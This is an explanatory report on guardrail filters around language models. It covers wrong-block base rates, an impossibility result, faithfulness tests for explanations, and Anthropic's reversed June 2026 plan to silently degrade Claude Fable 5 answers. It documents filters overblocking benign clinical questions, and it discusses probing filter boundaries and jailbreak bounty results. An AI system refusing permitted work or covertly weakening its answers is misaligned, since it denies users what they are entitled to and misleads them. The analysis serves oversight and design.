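# Transparency, explainability and reversibility in enterprise AI guardrails

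## What a guardrail is and why it will sometimes block the wrong thing

A guardrail is a filter that a company places around a large language model, the kind of program that writes a chat assistant's answers. The filter checks what people ask the model and what the model writes back, and it can block, alter or reroute either. As Islam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, what counts as acceptable varies by country, culture and organisation, and a separate filter lets each company enforce its own rules without retraining the model.

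*What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer from IBM, uses the word "guardrail" for almost any safeguard, including clean training data and access controls on servers. In this report, the word means only a filter that acts on live requests and answers.

Because filters make mistakes, people should be able to tell when a filter has acted (transparency), and someone should be able to check the reason (explainability) and undo a mistake while the answer is still useful (reversibility).

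### One request, from question to delivery

A pharmacist asks the hospital's AI assistant for staff at what dose paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) begins to damage the liver, a routine question for a pharmacist. The pharmacist is the user. The hospital is the deployer because it built the assistant into its software. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the guardrail, which may come from different companies. The auditor is whoever has to judge afterwards whether the system behaved properly, such as a compliance officer or a regulator.

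The hospital also has a policy, meaning the written or configured rules that the guardrail enforces. Suppose the policy forbids content that would help people harm themselves and permits clinical questions from staff.

The question first goes through an input check, which typically scores the text for each category of risk and blocks it if any score is above that category's threshold. *PGuard* (2026) describes an Alibaba guardrail with 29 such categories and separate thresholds for requests and answers. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, as Krantz and Jonker note. If the hospital's threshold for self-harm is 0.7 and the pharmacist's question scores 0.4, the question passes.

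The main model then writes an answer, and an output check scores it. Many assistants show text as the model produces it, so a check that waits for the full answer comes too late. Newer guardrails therefore score the answer while the model is still writing it. Of the unsafe answers that *PGuard* caught in tests, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text.

The answer to the pharmacist's question names a dose, mentions overdose and describes liver failure, and it scores 0.8 for self-harm. The system withholds it and, at the delivery step, shows the stock sentence "I can't help with that" instead. A block is any intervention that withholds an answer the person would otherwise have received. This one is a wrong block, or false positive, because the hospital's policy permits the question.

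A guardrail can redirect a user or replace an answer instead of refusing outright. In the trial *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a health chatbot sorted messages into on-topic and off-topic and steered users who sent off-topic ones back to the conversation. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested an assistant for colonoscopy patients in which a second model judged each answer, and those it judged incorrect were replaced with advice to contact the care provider. This reduced the error rate of one of the weaker models from 31.9% to 10.8%. But the scoring did not penalize needless referrals, so a filter could score better even while blocking more correct answers. The researchers warn that in real use, needless referrals would defeat the purpose of having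 an assistant.

### Keyword rules, guard models and the model's own refusals

The simplest guardrail is a keyword rule. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes one built into an offline diagnostic assistant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. The rule checks the clinician's text before the model starts and refuses several kinds of request, including questions about drug doses and lethal doses. It refuses only when the text contains both a word that marks a request and a word that marks a hazard, because a hazard word alone would block ordinary case notes recording which drug a patient had already received. The rule made no errors on 21 test questions, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. Accuracy is not the only argument for a rule in code, since it also gives the same verdict every time, anyone can test it, and it still works after a change of model.

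The pharmacist's question would probably trigger that rule too. In Aletheia, though, the block would be correct because the policy forbids dosing advice to anyone. A block is right or wrong only relative to a policy, so no one can count wrong blocks until the deployer has said what it permits.

Keyword rules work poorly when the same word is harmless in one sentence and alarming in another, as in Islam and Surdeanu's examples "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?" A guard model, a machine-learning model trained to judge whether a text breaks a policy, can take the surrounding words into account. But its decisions are less transparent than a keyword rule's. Nobody can read the reason for a decision from the model's millions or billions of internal numbers, although some recent guard models also output an explanation.

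A third kind of refusal looks identical on the screen but comes from the main model rather than a guardrail. Providers train their main models to decline certain requests, so the model may write "I can't help with that." Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated these refusals from guardrail blocks in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their guardrail replaced the model's response with a fixed sentence whenever it blocked, so they could count exact copies of that sentence as blocks and look for the model's own refusals among the rest. In one setting, with 100 disguised harmful requests per test, the guard model blocked 28 to 30 and the main model refused another 34 to 44.

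They could do this because they ran the system and knew the fixed sentence, whereas the pharmacist has neither advantage. Whether a refusal comes from a guardrail or from training also affects who can fix it. A deployer can often change a guardrail's threshold in an afternoon, but only the provider can fix a refusal that comes from training, if anyone can.

### Why most blocks can be wrong when violations are rare

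Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 break the policy. If the filter blocks 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 99,900, it makes 95 correct blocks and 999 wrong ones. About 91% of its 1,094 blocks are therefore wrong.

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that break the policy (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags, then

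share of blocks that are wrong = (1 − *b*)*f* / [*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is 0.1%, permitted requests far outnumber prohibited ones. The rate *f* would have to fall to about 0.095%, or about one wrong block per 1,050 permitted requests, just for correct blocks to equal wrong ones.

The filter is still useful. It lets 99% of permitted requests through, and a blocked request is about 87 times as likely to break the policy as a request picked at random. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm missed violations and wrong blocks do. Of the two, the harm from wrong blocks is the one a deployer can reduce afterward, by making blocks easy to notice and undo. A reviewer who looked at every block in this example would release about eleven out of twelve.

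OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). This indicates only the order of magnitude of the base rate, because such messages may not break any policy and a hospital's staff are not the general public. If the base rate is 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the share of blocks that are wrong rises to about 95%.

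The wrong-flag rate matters more, and published figures for it vary widely. The closest evidence to the pharmacist's case comes from Li, Sun and colleagues (2026). *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tested four guardrails on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 benign clinical questions from a medical-exam collection. Three small guard models, each with one to three billion parameters, blocked well over 90% of the harmful queries, but they also blocked 38, 53 and 74 of the benign questions. The fourth guardrail, OpenAI's moderation service, blocked only 2 benign questions but caught just 46% of the harmful queries.

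The table applies the same calculation to some of these rates, assuming 100,000 requests and 100 violations. The last row uses a hypothetical defence against impersonation and fraud from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does the same calculation.

| Filter | Catches | Wrongly flags | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |
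| Llama Guard 3 1B, rates from Li and colleagues | 98.6% | 7.4% | 99 | 7,393 | 99% |
| OpenAI moderation, rates from Li and colleagues | 46% | 0.2% | 46 | 200 | 81% |
| Stronger defence in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

The middle rows are a projection, since many real requests will look nothing like an exam question. *PGuard* reports that separate guard models flagged between 0.2% and 0.6% of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of tidy, ordinary instructions, and between about 5% and 15% of the prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The evaluation treats both sets as benign, so the true error rate is lower if some of the WildChat prompts deserved a block. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a rate measured on clean test prompts is a poor guide to the rate on a live system, and a deployer needs the rate on its own traffic.

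A guardrail can have a low rate of mistaken flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at the AI company Anthropic that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from the 0.38% reported for an earlier version. Even if every flag had been a mistake, that would be 50 in 100,000 requests. The guardrail has a narrow target, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few people's ordinary work involves these subjects. Forbidden requests about self-harm, by contrast, use the same words that pharmacists, nurses and toxicologists use at work.

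So wrong blocks are unlikely to fall evenly across a hospital. In Li and colleagues' test, the benign questions that Llama Guard 3 blocked included one about which infusion rates of two sedating drugs depress breathing in intensive care, and how clinicians can prevent it. Like the pharmacist, the person asking wants to know where the danger starts to avoid it. Filters can also block work in which nobody asks anything dangerous. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, researchers ran 200 emergency department notes through a cloud-hosted model. The content filter stopped 3 of them, which the researchers left out of the analysis.

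A guardrail can't safely allow every request that sounds professional, since about 40% of Li and colleagues' harmful queries came in a professional or forensic disguise. The filter works on text, but the evidence that separates the pharmacist from an imitator is often elsewhere, in a staff login or a job title that the guardrail may never receive.

### What the November 2026 impossibility result does and doesn't show

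Better guard models will lower these error rates, but whether a guard can avoid errors entirely depends on the policy it enforces. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) models a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that always finishes and returns a verdict, block or pass. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can always determine whether a given output violates it.

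If an algorithm can decide whether any given string is forbidden, running it on each output gives an exact guard. Conversely, an exact guard gives us such an algorithm. To decide whether a string is forbidden, we can search through prompts and random choices until the language model produces that string, then check the guard's verdict. The search always ends because the model can produce any string. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have an exact guard.

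A policy is decidable if a program can always determine whether an output complies with it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can scan for them, but a ban on programs that ever perform a harmful action is not. For any computer program, one can write a second that silently runs the first and does something harmful only if the first finishes. To judge whether the second is harmful, a guard would have to determine whether the first ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for all programs. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs.

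A guard can make errors on infinitely many possible strings and still have a very low error rate in use. The same paper shows that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that passes nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. However, no single method constructs such guards for every undecidable policy. Real systems also cap the length of an answer, which makes the set of possible outputs finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, though perhaps nobody can find or afford one. A low average error rate also doesn't guarantee protection against attackers, who look for the rare output that slips through.

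The theorem doesn't explain the pharmacist's blocked answer either, which was blocked because it scored 0.8 against a threshold of 0.7. A better guard model or a line of context about the user might have prevented that mistake. The real problem is also messier than the formal one, because the theorem treats a policy as a fixed set of strings, while the hospital wants the same paragraph about liver damage to reach a pharmacist and perhaps not a patient in crisis.

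The result does rule out a general promise that a guardrail will make no errors. Amer and colleagues conclude that when no guard can enforce a policy exactly, the policy should specify which errors it tolerates, at what rate and under what conditions of use, and who reviews the cases that go wrong. The simpler base-rate calculation supports the same conclusion, so a deployer should expect wrong blocks every day and plan for them.

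### The three requirements

Transparency means the person affected learns that a filter acted and which rule it applied. Explainability means each block comes with a reason that an auditor can check against what actually produced the decision. Reversibility means someone can undo a wrong block, and correct the setting or model that caused it, soon enough for the correction to matter.

Transparency, explainability and reversibility come from separate strands of work rather than one standard. Islam and Surdeanu make explainability their first principle for guardrails because reviewers and auditors may need to verify that a block fits the organisation's policies and the law. Amer and colleagues ask for ways to contest refused outputs and for people with the authority to revise the arrangement. They also note that telling people about a filter does not tell them what they have lost, which is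 a good reason not to treat a notice as the whole remedy.

A system can meet any one of the three and fail the other two. Suppose the system is transparent, and the pharmacist sees the message "A safety filter withheld this answer under the self-harm rule." If the system keeps no score and no copy of the text, an auditor who arrives a month later will find only a category name. And if there is no button to press and nobody to call, the pharmacist still lacks the answer.

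Suppose the hospital's log records the full answer, the score, the threshold, the version of the guard model and the phrases that drove the decision, and that an auditor can rerun the check and get the same result. The block is explainable, but the pharmacist saw "Something went wrong, please try again later," blamed the network, and had no way to ask for a review.

The system might instead pass the blocked question to another model, which answers it within seconds. This effectively undoes the block for the pharmacist. But the system doesn't tell the pharmacist about the filter or record a reason for the block, so if no second model is available next time, neither the pharmacist nor the hospital will know what to ask for.

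## Transparency: what people are told when a filter acts

When the hospital's assistant shows "I can't help with that," the pharmacist learns that no answer is coming and nothing else. Whoever runs the filter could disclose much more:

1. Notice that a filter withheld or changed the answer.
2. The layer that acted, which might be the hospital's guardrail, the provider's guardrail or the main model's own training.
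3. The reason code, meaning the category or rule that the guardrail names as the ground for the block. Here it is "self-harm."
4. The rule itself and its version, so that a reader can see what the policy forbade on the day of the block.
5. The score and the threshold, here 0.8 against 0.7.
6. Published error rates, which show how often the filter blocks permitted text and how often it misses prohibited text.

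A company doesn't have to work through the list in order, so it could publish careful error rates and still never tell anyone when the filter acts. A general warning is no substitute for notice. If the manual says that the assistant filters some answers, that applies equally to every answer, and the pharmacist still can't tell whether this one was filtered.

A filter can also act without the user being told, either by showing a false error message or by delivering an answer that looks complete but is worse than the one the model would have given. The weakened answer is more troubling, because the pharmacist has no reason to look elsewhere.

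### What the pharmacist, the administrator and the auditor need

The pharmacist, the hospital's administrator and an outside auditor each have a different decision to make, so they need different parts of the list.

| Disclosure | Pharmacist | Administrator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Stops retrying and looks elsewhere | Knows what staff saw | Checks that it appeared every time |
| Layer | Knows whom to ask | Knows whether the hospital can fix it | Knows whose filter to examine |
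| Reason code | Can contest the block | Counts blocks by category | Compares the code with the text |
| Rule and version | Useful in plain words | Needs the full text | Needs the text in force that day |
| Score and threshold | Little use | Tunes the filter | Reruns the decision |
| Error rates | Knows how much to trust a block | Compares filters | Verifies the figures |

The pharmacist has to decide whether to reword the question, look up the dose or ask someone to release the answer. A reason code helps, partly because the question itself may not be the problem. Anthropic warns on the help page for its Fable models that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A pharmacist who had attached a patient's notes about an overdose could waste ten minutes rewording a harmless question. Ideally,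 the notice would also point to the text that triggered the filter.

Telling the pharmacist the score doesn't help much, but telling them the error rate might. In the earlier calculation, about 91% of the filter's blocks were wrong. Staff who knew that would treat a block as a probable mistake worth reporting rather than a reprimand.

The administrator needs the score because it shows which fix would work. If most of the wrongly blocked questions score around 0.71 or 0.75, raising the threshold a little would let them through. If they score 0.98, no sensible threshold would let them through, and the hospital needs an exception for clinical questions or a different guard model. The administrator usually doesn't need the names of the people who asked. Staff who think the IT department reads their questions about fatal doses will stop asking them.

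The auditor has to check whether the hospital's account of its filter is true. That requires samples of both the text the filter passed and the text it blocked, since nobody can tell how much a filter misses by looking only at what it blocked. An auditor can see all this under a duty of confidentiality, which no company could impose on everyone who types a question.

### Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguards

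In June 2026 Anthropic tried silence on a small scale and gave it up within two days.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model for general use. A less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the release, the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described new filters for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When one of these filters caught a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice.

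The system card described a fourth filter, which the announcement left out. It looked for requests about developing frontier (most advanced) language models, such as help with large-scale training systems or AI chip design. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, preserves the original. According to that version, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user," and Fable 5 would give a worse answer instead of passing the request to another model. The system could do this by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity with "steering vectors," or making small adjustments to its weights.

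A weakened answer still counts as a block. Anthropic estimated that weakened answers would make up about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the company thought the developers it most worried about would ignore those terms.

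Fierce criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected responses from researchers and policy experts, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage." Lambert called it "appalling" and asked in his essay why Anthropic hadn't used a visible filter, as it had for the other subjects. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was using the best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, and that this would increase the imbalance of power.

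Anthropic reversed course late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Most of the company's statement appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company called its first choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It added, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." On June 11 it revised the system card and recorded the change in a log at the front.

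Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that the restriction enforces its terms of service and also serves national security, for example by keeping Claude from optimising chips that foreign adversaries develop. The original passage in the system card had cited the terms of service and the pace of AI development but not national security, so the dispute brought out a further reason that critics could then examine.

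In terms of the listed disclosures, Anthropic moved from a general warning to notice in each case, with a reason code for developers. It did less to clarify the rule, so developers whose work is close to frontier development still can't predict when the filter will act. Ready (2026) had pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that ordinary software companies now train their own models. Ready's small travel business, for example, runs a custom system for ranking results. Anthropic's examples don't show exactly where such work ends and frontier development begins. The revised system card repeats those examples and adds that the filter "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research."

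Anthropic has since kept its fallbacks visible. On its help page for the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it promises a notice whenever the model switches and a label showing which model answered.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic disowned its first choice, but the reasoning behind it wasn't foolish, and it applies to any filter with determined opponents. It goes like this:

1. People can probe a visible filter by sending requests and seeing which ones it blocks.
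2. Probing reveals the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it lets through.
3. A known boundary is easier to evade.
4. The protection lost this way outweighs what secrecy costs honest users.

Conclusion: the filter should act without telling the user.

According to Anthropic, hiding a filter is partly for the benefit of honest users. Because opponents can probe a visible filter, the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It can aim an invisible filter more narrowly and release it sooner, with "very few false positives." When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, it therefore warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

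Mowshowitz explains how visibility leads to wrong blocks. A visible downgrade gives everyone an "oracle" that shows what does and doesn't trigger the filter, so opponents can stay just outside the boundary. To compensate, the company widens the filter, which then also catches innocent questions that resemble forbidden ones.

If this is right, the choice is between a few hidden blocks and many visible ones. That is a harder choice than one between security and openness.

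#### Can people probe a visible filter?

Attackers can probe any filter that refuses, because "I can't help with that" already shows them that the request failed. Explaining that a safety filter was responsible tells them fairly little more, but it is very useful to a user such as a pharmacist, who would otherwise wonder whether the model lacked the information.

A vague refusal annoys users and still shows opponents which requests fail. To hide that signal, the system has to give something that passes for a real answer instead of refusing. The argument for hiding it therefore supports the silent weakening that Anthropic tried, but hardly supports the common practice of refusing without explanation.

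A weakened answer doesn't hide the filter completely, because a well-funded laboratory has experts who can test whether the advice works. Testing takes longer than reading a notice, so secrecy would still slow the laboratory down. But small companies and individuals are the least able to detect the weakening, and they are mostly not the ones Anthropic was worried about.

#### Does probing reveal the boundary?

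A plain notice that a filter acted shows which side of the boundary one request fell on. A score also shows how far the request was from the boundary, which is much more useful to someone trying to get around the filter. The risk of evasion is therefore a good reason to keep scores and thresholds from anonymous users, but a weak reason to withhold notice.

The boundary also moves, so what an opponent learns about it can go out of date within a day. The day after Fable 5's release, its filters diverted the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI. A day later the same question got a normal answer. People can report a wrong block only if they can see it. In this case, a journalist noticed the block, recognised it as absurd and published it.

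Providers can also watch for probing. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. But Mowshowitz notes that banning individual accounts does almost nothing against foreign adversaries, whom Anthropic named as the hidden filter's main target.

#### Is a known boundary easier to evade?

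Other things being equal, a visible filter must be at least somewhat easier to get around than a hidden one. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter was visible from the start, so it is useful evidence of whether such a filter can still withstand attacks. Participants in an outside bug bounty tested it for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method for getting past the safeguards. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that backed up or started again whenever the system blocked it, and Fable 5 resisted it better than the company's earlier public models did. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

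So companies can build visible filters that are hard to evade, but Fable 5's biology filter suggests that such filters may also block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the new filter still catches the requests it is meant to catch, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. The updated filter still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin.

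This fits Anthropic's claim that visibility means more wrong blocks for a time, about two months in this case. It doesn't prove the claim, because biology is a dangerous subject and the company was in a hurry to release the model, so it might have chosen a wide margin even for an invisible filter. The margin also doesn't always shrink over time. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, although it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

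#### Does the lost protection outweigh the cost to honest users?

Here the argument for silent weakening breaks down, mainly because it counts only the people whom the filter catches.

For those people, a weakened answer can do more damage than a refusal. Ready describes the position of a developer who gets bad advice from Claude about an AI component. The model may have made a mistake, the problem may have no solution, or a hidden policy may have taken effect, and the developer can't tell which. Each possibility calls for a different response, so the developer may spend days on the wrong one, or build on the bad advice without noticing that it's wrong.

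Anthropic never proposed silent weakening for medical questions, where it would be dangerous. A pharmacist at the hospital may act on a fluent answer with a vague or misleading dose, whereas a refusal would send them to a reference book.

It may also be hard to weaken a model on one subject without harming its work on others. Anthropic discloses, in a part of the system card about the model's welfare, that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures. The company expected the released version to have little effect beyond frontier model development, but users would have had no way to check this.

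Hidden changes also distort measurement. Understanding AI reports that critics worried academics could no longer benchmark the model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks. The system card adds that in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task. This lets readers see that the filters probably account for much of the gap. If the filters had silently weakened the answers instead, an outside tester would have concluded that Fable 5 was slightly worse at coding.

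A silent filter can also worry people whose queries it never touches. Mowshowitz accepts that blocking only 0.03% of queries is good in itself, but argues that it's a bad trade-off if the users behind 3% of queries worry that the filter may have acted. Out of 100,000 queries, that would be 30 silent blocks and 3,000 queries whose users worry about one. Mowshowitz would rather have ten times as many blocks, 300 in this example, if they were visible, especially as the people affected would still get an answer from a good model.

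The 3% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. I still think the direction is right, because every model gives some disappointing answers for ordinary reasons. Once users know that a silent filter exists, they can't rule it out as the cause of any of those answers. Anthropic's general warning made this worse in a way, because it gave all users a reason for doubt but no way to resolve it. Hiding the filter's existence too would have prevented the doubt only until somebody found out.

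A fair objection is that AI companies already shape answers invisibly. As Mowshowitz points out, training inhibits models on many subjects, sometimes in ways the companies don't understand. But training affects the model that everyone uses, so people can learn how it behaves by testing it. A hidden filter acts only on particular requests, so testing one set of questions may not show how the system will handle the next.

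The case for secrecy is even weaker for a hospital. Its users are staff with logins, and toxic doses of paracetamol are in standard reference works, so secrecy would protect very little. The company behind Fable 5 had reason to be careful about details because it was guarding against rival laboratories and perhaps governments.

### Limiting the detail by audience

A company can ease much of the disagreement by disclosing different amounts to different people. It can tell everyone that a filter acted and roughly why, and reserve the details that would help an attacker for people who need them and have accepted obligations in return.

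Anthropic already does some of this. Users of its apps see that the model has switched. Developers also get a category, and according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, they can tell a filter's block from a refusal by the model itself.

But this arrangement separates audiences by product, and an opponent can sign up as a developer. A company should therefore treat whatever it tells every developer as effectively public. It can give every developer a reason code, but it should share finer detail, such as scores from a filter that guards against weapons development, only under a contract or after checking the customer's identity. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, and similar verification could determine who sees a fuller account of a block. The hospital should still see its own threshold,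 because it has to set it.

The text of the rule can usually be shown to more of the listed audiences than the score can. The pharmacist's question shows why a reason code may not be enough. Since the August update, Fable 5 gives healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks but still hands toxicology requests to a weaker model. The dose at which paracetamol damages the liver falls under both subjects. A notice that named only "biology" would leave the pharmacist guessing, while one that explained the difference between clinical care and toxicology would at least show what to contest. That explanation would give an opponent little new information, since Anthropic has already published the distinction.

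Error rates are even safer to publish, because a percentage doesn't show where the boundary lies. Anthropic's announcements instead report how often the filters act. At launch, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the August update reduced biology fallbacks by 85%. Neither figure shows how often the filters were wrong when they acted.

Before a company can publish an error rate, it has to decide which rule defines an error. Diverting "What is protein?" was correct if the rule at launch was to divert almost all biology, but plainly a mistake if the rule was to stop people from making weapons. Anthropic calls such blocks false positives, which implies the narrower rule, although it built the filter to enforce the broader one. An auditor with access to the rule and a sample of decisions could count errors under both rules and publish the totals. The pharmacist could then use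 those figures to judge the filter, and the company would not have to reveal any scores.

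## Explainability: whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the hospital's notice cites the self-harm rule and gives a plausible reason: the answer contains a dose that someone could use to hurt themselves. If the guard model actually reacted to the word "fatal" in a standard warning that the hospital's software attaches to every answer about medicines, the hospital might write an exception for questions about doses, and the wrong blocks would continue.

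An explanation helps an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the decision. Several recent guard models give explanations that reviewers find acceptable, but there is much less evidence that those explanations are faithful.

### Four kinds of explanation

A guardrail's explanation can be a rule citation, highlighted words in the text, a written rationale, or a description of what change would have let the text pass, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

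| Kind | For the pharmacist's blocked answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a rule | "Self-harm" | What in the answer broke the rule |
| Highlighting words | The dose, "overdose" and "liver failure" | Why those words break the rule in a hospital |
| Writing a rationale | "The answer tells the reader how much of a common drug causes serious harm" | Whether the guard relied on this reasoning |
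| Stating a change | "The answer would pass without the dose" | Whether the change is one the hospital can accept |

How much a cited rule explains depends on the filter. With a keyword rule like Aletheia's, the cited rule is the code that made the decision, so the explanation is necessarily faithful. One cloud vendor sells checks that translate a policy into formal logic, and their explanations are also faithful if the translation is correct. With a guard model, the category name correctly shows which score crossed the threshold but not why the score was high.

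The guard model's category may also differ from the hospital's rule. Developers train many guard models on public prompts labelled by people who didn't know about the hospital's exception for clinical questions. The guard may therefore block a clinical question that fits its "self-harm" category but that the hospital's policy allows.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that pick out the words behind their decisions, distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it matches what a person would have highlighted, and faithful if it picks out what the model relied on most. Comparing human and model highlights measures only plausibility.

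In the hospital's case, the sentence about the dose is plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting the word "fatal" in the standard warning would look absurd, but it would be faithful and more useful, because it would show the hospital what to fix.

A block can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. If the guard did rely on the word "overdose", the auditor still has to decide whether the hospital's policy makes that a good reason. But there is little point in debating a reason that didn't affect the decision.

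### Two deletion tests

*ERASER* measures faithfulness by deleting words and running the model again. For a guard model, let *f*(*x*) be the block score of the whole text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the score depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency means that the highlighted words produce nearly the full score by themselves, so lower is better despite the name.

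Suppose the hospital tries a second guard model, one that highlights words. (The scores here are invented.) It gives the pharmacist's answer a score of 0.96 and highlights the dose, "overdose" and "liver failure". When the auditor deletes those words, the score falls to 0.31, so comprehensiveness is 0.65. When the auditor keeps only those words, the score is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.06. At a threshold of 0.7, the answer would have passed without the highlighted words, and those words alone would have triggered a block, which is good evidence that the highlights are faithful.

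The two tests can also disagree. Suppose the answer mentions overdose in several places, and the auditor compares two possible highlights:

| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full sentence about overdose | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The word "overdose" wherever it appears | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The sentence is enough to trigger a block, but deleting it changes little because the other mentions remain. The repeated word therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness, while the sentence scores higher on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the same problem among researchers' measures, which can rank two explanations of one decision in opposite orders. A provider that advertises a single "faithfulness score" should say which test it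 ran.

Deleting words also leaves fragments, and a guard trained on whole sentences may react to them unpredictably, so part of any fall in the score may come from the gaps. The auditor can check this by deleting the same number of words at random. If that also cuts the score from 0.96 to about 0.3, the original test is little evidence that the guard relied on the highlighted words.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that developers can inflate deletion-test scores by making a model respond differently when it detects missing words. On one dataset, the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy on its task stayed the same. An auditor should therefore run these tests independently instead of accepting the provider's figures.

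### LEG: highlighting words alongside the verdict

Islam and Surdeanu designed their guard model, LEG, to highlight words in a prompt while judging it. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the prompt and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it.
2. LEG combines the vectors into a weighted average, and an output layer (a "head") uses this to classify the whole prompt as safe or unsafe.
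3. Another head uses each word's own vector to mark that word as safe or unsafe. The words marked unsafe are the explanation.

The two heads share an encoder, but neither receives the other's output. The verdict doesn't depend on which words are highlighted, so the design alone can't guarantee that the highlights show the real reason for it.

To train the word head, Islam and Surdeanu needed prompts with the unsafe words marked, but the public datasets label only whole prompts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini mark the words. Because language models tend to go along with whatever a question assumes, the researchers asked about each prompt twice, once why it was considered safe and once why it was considered unsafe. They kept the labels only if the model reached the correct verdict both times, which meant contradicting one of the questions, and only for words that appeared in both replies. For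 the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", this left "hack" and "steal personal data" but dropped "account". The method produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86% in another. LEG learned only the verdict from the other prompts.

Training minimises a joint loss, a single number that measures the errors of both heads:

*L* = *L*ₚ/(2σₚ²) + *L*ₑ/(2σₑ²) + log σₚ + log σₑ

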